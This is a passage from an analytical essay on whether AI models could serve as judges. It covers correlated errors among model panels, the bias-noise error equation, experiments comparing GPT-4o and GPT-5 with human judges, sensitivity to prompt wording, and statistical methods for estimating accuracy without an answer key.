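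Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability that each model gave to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained only a little of this. A court that replaced every member of its panel with a better model might therefore get better individual votes but gain less from combining them.

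### Nine models, about two votes

There is a standard way to express how much information a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. If *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together, the effective number of votes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ).

The panel's share of correct votes then varies from case to case as much as it would among that many independent voters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula's use for correlated majority votes to Ladha and the statistician Philip Boland.

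Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human readers as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the nine models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced their number of independent votes from about 2.2 to 1.9.

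The panel's majority was right on 72% of the items. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been about 0.02%.

Kohli concludes that the panel did not really improve on its best member, which was right on 71.8% of the items. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But someone without an answer key can't tell which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the first set, so the panel beat a model chosen at random by 4.5 points on average. Hasday's comparison is likewise with a randomly assigned judge.

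Results from legal questions are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, so the researchers conclude that voting doesn't help. But the models averaged only 74.6%, and the majority beat 11 of the 15.

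Several of the hardest questions in that test were misleading cases for machines. Some depended on a court ruling too recent for the models to know about, or on a document they didn't have. In others the right answer was "none of the above" or "both", but the models tended to choose a plausible specific option. Adding more models with the same weaknesses would not have helped with these questions.

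### What effective votes leave out

The two imaginary courts show that the effective number of votes doesn't determine how accurate the majority is. In the first court, two judges are both right in 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 55%, of cases, compared with 49% if their votes were independent. The correlation is therefore 0.29, and eleven judges are worth about 2.9 votes. Three independent judges of competence 0.7 would be right 78% of the time, but the court's majority of eleven is right just under 70% of the time. In the second court, the correlation is 0.19, the eleven judges are worth about 3.8 votes, and their majority is right 81% of the time. So a panel can be useful even if its effective number of votes is low, and a higher number doesn't guarantee that the majority beats a single judge.

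Actual panels vary in the same way. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and instructions as judges. Their errors correlated at 0.36 on average, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, only slightly more than Kohli's panel of nine was worth. Yet the panel did better than any of its members. Errors correlated more within a family of models (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than rewording the instructions for one already on the panel.

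Shared errors also limit how accurate a panel of any size can be. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove this for a model in which each voter has a hidden score that determines whether it is right. Part of the score is common to all voters and the rest is private. Adding voters averages out the private parts but not the common part. If each voter is right 70% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.4, the limit is about 80% by their formula.

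Asking one model the same question many times has a similar limit. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* shows that, as repetitions increase, the accuracy of the most common answer approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. On the remaining questions, more repetition makes it more likely that the most common answer is wrong.

Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions and found one on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer and six on which 36 of them did. It attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Kohli's key may also be wrong in places, because it records what most readers thought, and most readers can be wrong about an ambiguous pair of sentences.

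Human judges may share fewer errors than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten human readers are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice the figure for the models. But he simulated each reader by drawing answers at random from each item's pool of 100. This removes any habits of thought that particular readers share across items, so the estimate may be too high. Judges who attended similar law schools and read the same precedents may share more such habits than a random group of readers.

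Someone who has measured the shared errors can allow for them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. It uses the statistical model to choose how many votes a committee should require when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as when a court would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. To do the same for its own panel, a court would first need past cases whose right answers it knew.

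## Does greater consistency show greater accuracy?

Greater consistency does not by itself show greater accuracy, because a judge who sentenced every offender to five years, whatever the crime, would be perfectly consistent. Consistency is still an appealing argument for machine judges because anyone can observe it without knowing the correct verdict. Judges who read the same file often give different verdicts, while a machine can give the same verdict every time it reads that file.

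### Bias and noise

For verdicts that are numbers, such as prison terms, a short equation relates consistency to accuracy. Suppose many judges separately sentence the same offender, and the right sentence is *t* months. Their bias, *b*, is their average sentence minus *t*. Each judge's error is then *b* + *d*, where *d* is the distance between that judge's sentence and the average one, and the square of this error is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². When we average over all the judges, the middle term disappears, because the sentences above the average cancel those below it. What remains is

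mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the sentences, or the square root of the average *d*². Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised this "error equation" in their book *Noise* (2021).

A court can measure noise, the variation between judges' sentences for the same case, without knowing the right sentence. If one judge gives 30 months and another gives 42, they differ by 12 months whatever the offender deserved. But nobody can measure bias without knowing the right sentence, because bias is the gap between the average sentence and the right one.

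Suppose the judges of one court and two machines all err towards harshness, by these amounts in months:

| | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 3 | 4 | 9 + 16 = 25 |
| Machine A | 4 | 1 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
| Machine B | 6 | 0 | 36 + 0 = 36 |

Machine A is more accurate than the judges, although it is more biased. Machine B is the least accurate of the three, but a court that could measure only noise would rank it first because it is perfectly consistent.

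The court can learn a little more if the judges and the machines all decide the same cases. The difference between their average sentences equals the difference between their biases, because the right sentence cancels out. So the court could discover that Machine A is one month harsher than the judges and Machine B three months harsher, without knowing how harsh the judges are. If the judges' unknown bias is *b* months, Machine A's extra month raises the mean squared error by 2*b* + 1, and its lower noise reduces it by 16 − 1 = 15. Machine A is therefore more accurate than the judges unless they are more than 7 months too harsh. For Machine B, the increase is 6*b* + 9 and the reduction is 16, so it is more accurate than the judges only if they are less than about 1.2 months too harsh.

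If a machine's average sentence matched the judges' exactly, any reduction in noise would make it more accurate, and the argument would need no premise about bias. But the averages would have to match in each case, not just overall. A machine that was three months harsher than the judges on thieves and three months more lenient on drunk drivers might still have the same overall average.

### The average of several judges

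The same algebra shows that the squared error of several judges' average sentence never exceeds the judges' average squared error, even if the judges are not competent or independent. Let *m* be the average of their sentences. The judges' average squared error equals the squared error of the average, (*m* − *t*)², plus the average squared distance between their sentences and *m*. That second quantity can't be negative.

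Suppose three judges would sentence the same offender to 2, 4 and 9 years, an average of 5. If the right sentence is 3 years, the judges' squared errors are 1, 1 and 36, which average 12.7, while the average sentence has a squared error of 4. If the right sentence is 8 years, the judges' squared errors are 36, 16 and 1, which average 17.7, while the average sentence has a squared error of 9. Averaging reduces the squared error by about 8.7 in both cases, because the reduction depends only on how far apart the judges' sentences are. If all three judges had chosen 9 years, averaging would not have reduced the error.

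This guarantee applies to a randomly assigned judge's expected error, not to every judge. When the right sentence is 3 years, two of the three judges come closer to it than the average does. The average still has the lower expected error because it avoids the risk of a nine-year sentence. If a sentence counted as correct only if it was within one year of the right one, the average would do worse than a randomly assigned judge, since two of the judges would be right and the average wrong.

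Yes-or-no verdicts can also be scored by squared error. If "guilty" counts as 1 and "not guilty" as 0, and two of three judges convict an innocent defendant, the average of their verdicts is 2/3. Its squared error is 4/9, which is less than the judges' average squared error of 2/3. But a court must either convict or acquit, so it has to round the average up to 1. That raises the squared error to 1, which is worse than the judges' average. Whether rounding helps or hurts depends on how often the majority is right, so the argument again depends on the premises of the jury theorem.

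For prison terms, an advocate of Hasday's machine could do without those premises by having it issue the judges' mean sentence. The median, which Hasday suggests, doesn't have the same guarantee. If the right sentence in the example were 12 years, the median of 4 years would have a squared error of 64, while the judges' squared errors would average 57.7 and the mean sentence would have a squared error of 49.

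The machine also has to predict the average well. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used judges' average sentence as a benchmark, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct one. Every model it tested was closer to that average than the judges were, and it concludes that such models are "closer to any plausible ground truth". This goes too far, because a machine can be closer to the average and still be further from the right sentence. Suppose the judges average 60 months with a noise of 12, and a machine gives 66, which is half as far from the average as a typical judge. If the right sentence is 60 months, the machine's squared error is 36 and the judges' is 144. If the right sentence is 40 months, the machine's is 26² = 676 and the judges' is 20² + 12² = 544. The machine is more accurate only if the right sentence is above 51 months. Believing that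 it is requires an assumption about the judges' bias, though the assumption may well be safe in a given case.

### Models that outperform the expert they copy

Removing the noise from an expert's judgements can be enough to make them more accurate. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated each of 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test scores. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted the ratings as a weighted sum of the eleven test scores. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, while the formulas' predictions averaged 0.31.

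The formulas contained no information that the psychologists hadn't put into their ratings. A psychologist who gives weight to a certain score will give it more on some days than on others, while the formula applies the same weight every time. In a meta-analysis of five decades of similar work, covering 249 tasks, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth (2008) found that replacing people with formulas fitted to their own judgements usually improved accuracy, though not under all conditions.

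Goldberg's improvement was small, and a correlation can't detect constant bias. If a formula added three months to every prison sentence, its correlation with the right sentences would stay the same. Robyn Dawes (1979) reported that on Goldberg's data, formulas with random weights had a correlation of 0.30, about as good as the formulas fitted to the psychologists, provided each score counted in the right direction. So a consistent formula can beat an expert even if its weights are crude, but somebody has to know whether each score should count for or against a verdict.

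This finding supports a second argument from process for machine judges, besides the majority vote. Hasday sees no reason to expect a machine that copies a single judge to be more accurate. But if some of that judge's mistakes come from fatigue or mood, a model of the judge would leave them out. The New York bail study found something similar, since an algorithm trained to predict the judges' decisions outperformed the judges.

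A formula will also miss a rare fact that any person would notice. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But Meehl worried that experts see such exceptions too often. Judges who depart from a rule may be responding to a real exception, or they may only be adding noise.

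### A fact that should not matter

Experimenters can look for mistakes without an answer key by changing a legally irrelevant fact in a case. The right verdict stays the same, so if the verdicts shift, some of them are wrong. Suppose judges uphold 60% of convictions when the defendant is unpleasant and 40% when he is pleasant. If his manner is irrelevant, half of the verdicts are wrong, whichever verdict is right.

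A judge who upheld every conviction without reading the file would pass this test, so a good experiment also varies something that should matter. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn varied both kinds of factor in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal, adapted from a real case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether the general had to have directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that did not require this, which supported the conviction, and the others received one that did. Separately, some read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who ridiculed the tribunal. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more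 than the defendant's character, but the precedent had no detectable effect.

In *Judge AI* (2026), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran the model 25 times on each of the four versions and compared its decisions with those of the judges and 91 law students. The table shows the share of convictions each group upheld, calculated from the differences the paper reports and accurate to about one percentage point.

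| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Remorseful defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Unrepentant defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |

The judges responded strongly to the defendant's character, while the students and GPT-4o responded mainly to the precedent. But GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of convictions when the precedent pointed to reversal. These decisions were not necessarily mistakes, because the precedents were not binding.

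The experiment split 31 judges across four versions, so the judges' figures are uncertain, and their apparent tendency to decide against precedent is probably an accident of the small sample. The finding that precedent had no effect on them is better supported, because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) also found no effect in a larger experiment of the same kind, with 299 judges from seven countries.

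Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it, which is a mistake on any theory of law. GPT-4o never contradicted itself in this way.

The defendant's character did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, perhaps partly because the model worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, which were too long for it to read in full. Among later models that could read the full documents, the defendant's character affected the decisions of some, including Meta's Llama 4 Scout, but not those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

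### A car accident in Kansas

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, used a routine case rather than a war-crimes appeal, which is unusual for an American judge. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a claim by a woman injured in a car her friend was driving. Nebraska law would have let her recover the full $750,000 for her pain and other non-economic losses, but Kansas law capped that recovery at $250,000.

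Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where a looser standard requires the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend deserved more sympathy, making eight versions in all.

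In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, 25 times on each of the eight versions. In all 200 runs, it gave the answer that Klerman and Spamann considered correct, while the judges gave that answer 52% of the time. Sympathy made no significant difference to the model's answers or the judges'. Because the runs repeat the same eight versions with the same model, they are more like asking one very consistent judge about eight cases than polling 200 judges.

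The 52% figure makes the judges look worse than they were. Only 13 of the 61 had to apply the Wyoming rule, and 10 of them followed it. The other 48 had to apply the South Dakota standard, and 22 of them chose the state where both friends lived. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard requires this choice, because it tells courts to weigh several connections, including the place of the injury. Some of the 26 judges who chose otherwise may have weighed those connections differently.

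In 14 of those 26 decisions, though, the judge was confused and wrote that the friends lived in different states. The driver had moved away after the accident, but the judge should have gone by where they lived when it happened.

We can also calculate the minimum number of judges who erred without deciding what the law required. If judges split over identical files and the case has a right answer, at least as many judges are wrong as there are in the smaller group. Of the 13 judges who read one South Dakota version, for example, six chose Kansas law and seven chose Nebraska law, so at least six were mistaken. Adding up the smaller groups in all eight versions shows that at least 17 of the 61 judges, or 28%, were mistaken. This holds even if sympathy is a proper ground for a decision, because judges who read the same version read about the same people.

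GPT-5 never disagreed with itself, so no such floor exists for it, but consistency alone doesn't make it right. GPT-4.1, an older model, was just as consistent but scored 50%, because it always applied the law of the state where both friends lived. This was correct in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case.

### Is a departure from the rule a mistake?

Whether GPT-5 was more accurate than the judges depends on what they should have been aiming for. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, but Klerman and Spamann read the law as calling for it in 46%. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her compensation. If full compensation was always the right result, the judges were more accurate, because 69% of them reached it and GPT-5 did so only half the time.

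Few lawyers would defend that as the legal standard, since a legislature had enacted the cap. But the judges' discomfort wasn't unusual. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, soon after the experiment, for violating the right to a jury trial, and courts in other states have rejected similar caps.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran reject the possibility that GPT-4o was simply a better judge than the humans. They take the legal realists' view that judges are right to depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome, and that doing so helps to maintain public confidence in the law. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o decided like the students. They argue that unless students make better judges than professionals do, we have to conclude that GPT-4o is the worse judge. Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture, asking "Would you want law students to be judges?", according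 to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

The argument is weaker than it sounds. Students may be worse judges overall, because they know less about trials, evidence and people, but still be better at applying a precedent in an hour. Similarly, new drivers are worse than their parents but may be more likely to keep to the speed limit. The comparison would count against GPT-4o only if experience had improved the professionals' verdicts in this case, which is the question at issue. Posner and Saran also concede that there is no objective standard for judging whose decisions were better. *Silicon Formalism* leaves the matter more open, ending with the question of whether the newer models are becoming better or worse than human judges.

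A realist also has to separate good departures from precedent from random ones. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was remorseful, about 40% of the judges upheld the conviction and 60% reversed it. Perhaps mercy was right in that case, or the precedent was, but the judges all read the same file, so they can't all have had good reason for their decisions. A general defense of discretion therefore doesn't justify the random variation in their verdicts.

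Machines have the opposite weakness of being too rigid. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models varied far less than the people, but they largely ignored what was just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice. People balanced the two. Asking the models to consider the litigants' circumstances, or to predict what judges would do, made the models only somewhat less rigid.

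In the error equation, rigidity is a bias that appears wherever law and fairness conflict. Suppose a rule gives a claimant nothing, fairness would give her $100,000, and the right award is a compromise of $40,000. A machine that follows the rule is always wrong by $40,000, and one that follows fairness is always wrong by $60,000. Judges whose awards average $40,000 with a noise of $30,000 are more accurate than either machine. If their noise were $50,000, they would be less accurate than the machine that follows the rule.

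Posner and Saran mostly failed to make GPT-4o less rigid. They told it to decide the version with the remorseful defendant and the supportive precedent as a legal realist would, and it upheld the conviction every time, adding only that the rule served good purposes. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in all four versions, although the rate among real judges ranged from about 40% to 100%. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to build Hasday's majority-copying judge by asking a general-purpose model how judges would vote, at least with a model of that generation.

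### When the wording changes the answer

Some judges and scholars want to use language models for the narrower task of finding out what ordinary people understand by a legal term. One federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters think the models are already "good enough" to help with interpretation in real cases, according to *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026). They also argue that evidence from a model leaves less room for a judge's subjective choices. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise.

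One practical reason to agree with them is that somebody has to choose the model and write the question, and both choices can affect the answer. Posner and Saran describe several tests that found this. Jonathan Choi found that models were highly sensitive to the phrasing of a question and often disagreed with one another. Brandon Waldon and colleagues found that small changes in wording could produce very different answers to legal questions. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which party should win a series of invented disputes. The models often changed their answers to the same question, even on the setting meant to remove randomness, and some did so on up to half of the questions.

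Those tests used models that are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Posner and Saran rewrote GPT-5's instructions to say that it was in an experiment and which facts the researchers had varied, and it still followed the law every time. But their case had a fairly clear answer, and a model is more likely to change its verdict when the arguments are close. In the war-crimes case, the defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answer once it was asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge.

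A fair measurement of a machine's noise therefore has to include the variation caused by rewording. Suppose Machine A, with its bias of 4 months and noise of 1, also varies by 5 months when someone rephrases the file without changing its meaning. If the two kinds of variation are unrelated, its squared noise is 1 + 25 = 26 and its mean squared error is 16 + 26 = 42, compared with 25 for the human judges. Testing it repeatedly on the same text would have missed nearly all of this noise.

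The court could recover most of the accuracy by averaging the sentences the machine gives over many rewordings. With 25 unrelated rewordings, the squared noise falls to 26/25, or about 1, and the mean squared error returns to about 17.

Lawyers can also exploit this kind of noise. They seldom know before filing a brief which judge will read it, and they can't try out a hundred drafts on that judge. But if they have access to the court's model, they can test every draft and file the one that wins most often. The side with more money for testing would then turn the machine's noise into a bias in its favour.

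## Can patterns of agreement reveal error rates without an answer key?

Giving a machine the same case repeatedly measures only its noise. If several raters, human or machine, decide the same cases separately, their agreement can reveal more, because raters who are usually right usually agree. Since the 1970s, statisticians have used patterns of agreement to estimate each rater's error rate without knowing any of the right answers. Their methods rest on assumptions about how the raters' errors are related, and the agreement rates can't confirm all of them.

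### Medical tests with no definitive reference

Doctors often have no definitive test to check a new one against. None exists for latent tuberculosis, and researchers compare new malaria tests with an expert's microscope readings, usually without knowing how accurate the expert is. According to *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, ignoring the reference's errors can make a new test look worse than it is. If the expert reads 90% of blood samples correctly, a perfect test will agree with the expert on only 90% of them.

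The statisticians Hui and Walter (1980) found a way to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests at once. A test's sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of infected people it detects, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of healthy people it clears. If a share *π* of the population is infected, the probability that both tests are positive is

*Se*₁ × *Se*₂ × *π* + (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂) × (1 − *π*).

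The first part covers infected people whom both tests detect, and the second covers healthy people whom both tests wrongly flag. The other three combinations of results have similar formulas. The four frequencies must add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent equations for five unknowns. A second population adds three equations but only one unknown, its own infection rate, which makes six equations for six unknowns.

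*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions. The two populations must have different infection rates, because otherwise the second adds no new equations. Each test must be equally accurate in both populations. The tests' results must be independent of each other among infected subjects and among healthy ones. In principle, a court system could use the same method on a judge and a machine that both decided every case in two districts, provided the districts had different shares of guilty defendants.

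The estimates can require a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test with a true sensitivity of 70%, and found that 50,000 samples would estimate it only to within about 5 percentage points. The World Organisation for Animal Health recommends such methods for validating tests, but *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the estimates depend on the statistical model the researcher chooses.

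### Three judges and no answer key

*Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* reports a counting rule from Hui and Walter, by which three raters and one population are enough to estimate error rates without an answer key. The simplest case needs only school algebra. Suppose judges A, B and C separately decide the same criminal cases. Suppose also that guilty and innocent defendants are equally common, that each judge is as accurate about the guilty as about the innocent, and that the judges' errors are independent.

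Record each guilty verdict as +1 and each acquittal as −1, then multiply A's vote by B's. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. With only two possible verdicts, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. We would therefore get the same product if we scored each judge +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If A is right with probability *p*₁, A's average score is *p*₁ − (1 − *p*₁), or 2*p*₁ − 1. When errors are independent, the average of a product equals the product of the averages, so

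average product of A's and B's votes = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

The left side is the share of cases in which A and B agree minus the share in which they disagree, so anyone can calculate it without an answer key. The three pairs of judges give three such equations for three unknown accuracies.

Suppose A and B agree in 74% of cases, A and C in 66%, and B and C in 62%. The average products are 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. If we multiply the two figures that involve A and divide by the one that doesn't, the terms for B and C cancel:

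(2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2*p*₁ − 1 is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, so B is right 80% of the time and C is right 70%.

But 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8, which would make the judges right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. If all three judges reversed every verdict, they would agree with one another exactly as often, so no amount of voting data can rule out this mirror solution. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that at least one judge is right more often than wrong. The same follows for the other two, because they agree with that judge more than half the time. This is a modest assumption about a whole class of cases, and legal training gives some reason to accept it.

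Small samples can produce impossible results. In 100 cases, chance could easily make B and C agree 57 times instead of the expected 62, and the formula would then put A's accuracy at 102%.

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a more general method that handles any number of raters and allows each to be better at recognising some answers than others. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each rater's error rates against them. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to raters with lower estimated error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

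In the example, if A votes to convict while B and C vote to acquit, the odds that each judge is right are 9 to 1 for A, 4 to 1 for B and 7 to 3 for C. Multiplying the odds for B and C gives 28 to 3, or about 9.3 to 1, which slightly outweighs A's 9 to 1. The acquittal therefore has only about a 51% chance of being right, even though two of the three judges voted for it.

### When the judges make the same mistakes

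Now suppose that A and B are still right 90% and 80% of the time, but the same evidence tends to mislead both. They are both wrong in 7.5% of cases instead of 2%, and they agree in 85% of cases instead of 74%. The average product of their votes rises to 0.70, and the same calculation gives accuracies of about 0.98 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.67 for C. It overestimates A and B because their errors overlap, and it underestimates C, although C's verdicts haven't changed.

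If B and A were language models and C a human judge, the method would raise B's apparent lead over C from 10 percentage points to about 20. This is a realistic worry, because different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes.

A fourth judge can help expose the problem, because four judges form six pairs but have only four unknown accuracies. Suppose judge D is right 70% of the time and makes independent errors. If all the judges' errors were independent, multiplying the figures for A and B and for C and D would give the same result as multiplying the figures for A and C and for B and D. The products are 0.70 × 0.16 = 0.112 and 0.32 × 0.24 = 0.077, so some of the judges must share errors.

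*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) develops a similar alarm for three automated classifiers, but also describes a case in which the estimates looked sensible but were badly wrong. The estimated share of one answer was 21%, when the true share was 40%. Counting majority votes would have given a closer estimate of 45%.

An alarm based on pairs of judges also fails to go off if all the judges share errors to the same degree. In the first imaginary court from the discussion of the jury theorem, every judge is right with probability 0.9 in 60% of cases and 0.4 in the other 40%. Any two of them agree in 70% of cases (0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.52). Because this figure is the same for every pair, the equations are consistent, but solving them gives each judge an accuracy of 82% when the true figure is 70%.

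Even a complete record of the votes of hundreds of judges wouldn't reveal their error rate. It would show that they split about 90 to 10 in most cases and 60 to 40 in the rest, but not which side was right. The same votes would mean an average accuracy of 78% if the majority is right in the closer cases, and 70% if the minority is.

The method can also fail if judges are better at recognising guilt than innocence. Three judges who convicted everybody would always agree, so the formula would give them an error rate of zero, although they would be wrong about every innocent defendant. A court that knew half its defendants were innocent would notice the excess of convictions, but courts don't usually know the proportion. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) gives a more general formula, with separate error rates for each true answer and extra terms for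 shared errors. It criticises earlier work for multiplying the judges' overall error rates.

### Scoring a machine against human raters

Researchers more often test a machine by counting its matches with human answers. This score can mislead, as agreement with higher courts can, because the machine may share the humans' mistakes. In an example from *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021), the human answers are right 90% of the time and a machine matches 90% of them. The machine could be right every time, or only 80% of the time if it repeats all the humans' mistakes and adds as many of its own.

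Using a panel of humans doesn't reliably solve this. In one of the paper's constructed examples, one machine is right 74% of the time and another 64%. The better machine agrees with single raters slightly more often than the other does (61.5% to 61.4%), but agrees with the majority of three raters slightly less often (63.1% to 63.3%). The three raters are nearly evenly divided on many of the cases where the better machine outperforms the other, so their majority is often wrong there.

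Resnick and colleagues conclude that when a right answer exists but nobody can observe it, and a mistake does equal harm in easy and hard cases, no way of scoring against human answers is theoretically justified. They consider this combination of conditions uncommon, but criminal trials seem to be an important example. Guilt is a fact that often stays hidden, and a wrongful conviction harms an innocent person just as much when the evidence was misleading as when it was clear.

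For tasks where human opinion is itself the standard, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive, one proposed measure is rater equivalence, the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement scores as well as the machine's. To find it, researchers take items that many people have rated and set aside one person's rating. They then try to predict that rating from one other person's, then from two others' combined, and so on, until the group predicts it as well as the machine does.

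A program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 raters, though with a wide margin of error. A program that judged the credibility of news events was worth only 0.48, which is like asking one person about roughly half the events and guessing the rest from the overall average. Reddit votes were worth only 2.39 raters as a guide to which of two images people prefer, even though most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

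The result depends on how well the human ratings are combined. The preferred method uses other items to estimate how likely the next rating is to be "yes" after, for example, two "yes" ratings and one "no". When the researchers instead used the raw share of "yes" ratings as the prediction, the human groups' predictions were overconfident, and the Reddit votes appeared to be worth 11.41 raters.

A machine judge with a rater equivalence of three would predict another judge's verdict as well as three colleagues' verdicts could. That would be useful evidence for anyone building Hasday's majority-copying judge, but it wouldn't show that the machine was accurate. For instance, the machine's score would fall if it acquitted Dietrich's innocent defendant who falsely confessed.

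### Can a machine replace one of the raters?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a yes-or-no test of whether a researcher can replace the people who label data with a language model. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model passes if it does well enough in at least half of these comparisons.

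On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed when given suitable instructions. Results varied even within a single task. On images of skin lesions, the models judged colour well but struggled with shape.

A model can pass the test even if it is worse than the people it replaces, because models are cheap and the test gives them an allowance for that. The allowance was 20 percentage points when the annotators were experts. Suppose a model does at least as well as an expert on 70% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 85%. The 15-point gap is smaller than the allowance, so with enough items the model would win that comparison.

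Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for questions with a fixed set of answers, a model gets the best possible score on their measure by always giving the annotators' majority answer. If Hasday's machine predicted judges perfectly, it would get that score even if the majority was wrong. The test can measure how well such a machine copies the majority, but we need a separate argument for why it should.

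The original test needs the same people to label every item, which would be hard to arrange in a court system. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their test repeatedly draws three or more human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, a model passes if the data show that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and 71 of the 201 combinations tested (35%) passed. With the best instructions for each model, 47% passed.

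About 100 items were often enough, but each item still needs several human labels, and a trial court normally gives only one verdict per case. The test also assumes that the model should preserve whatever the human raters have in common, which in a court would include any mistakes most judges make.

### When more than one answer is defensible

These tests usually ask each rater for a single answer, even if the rater thinks two answers are reasonable. Suppose a judge and a machine assess 100 park cases identically, and in 20 of them both consider a fine and no fine equally defensible. If the judge picks no fine in those 20 cases and the machine picks a fine, their answers match in only 80 cases. A second machine that differs from the first only in considering no fine the sole defensible answer in those 20 cases would match the judge's answers in all 100, even though it assesses 20 of them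 differently.

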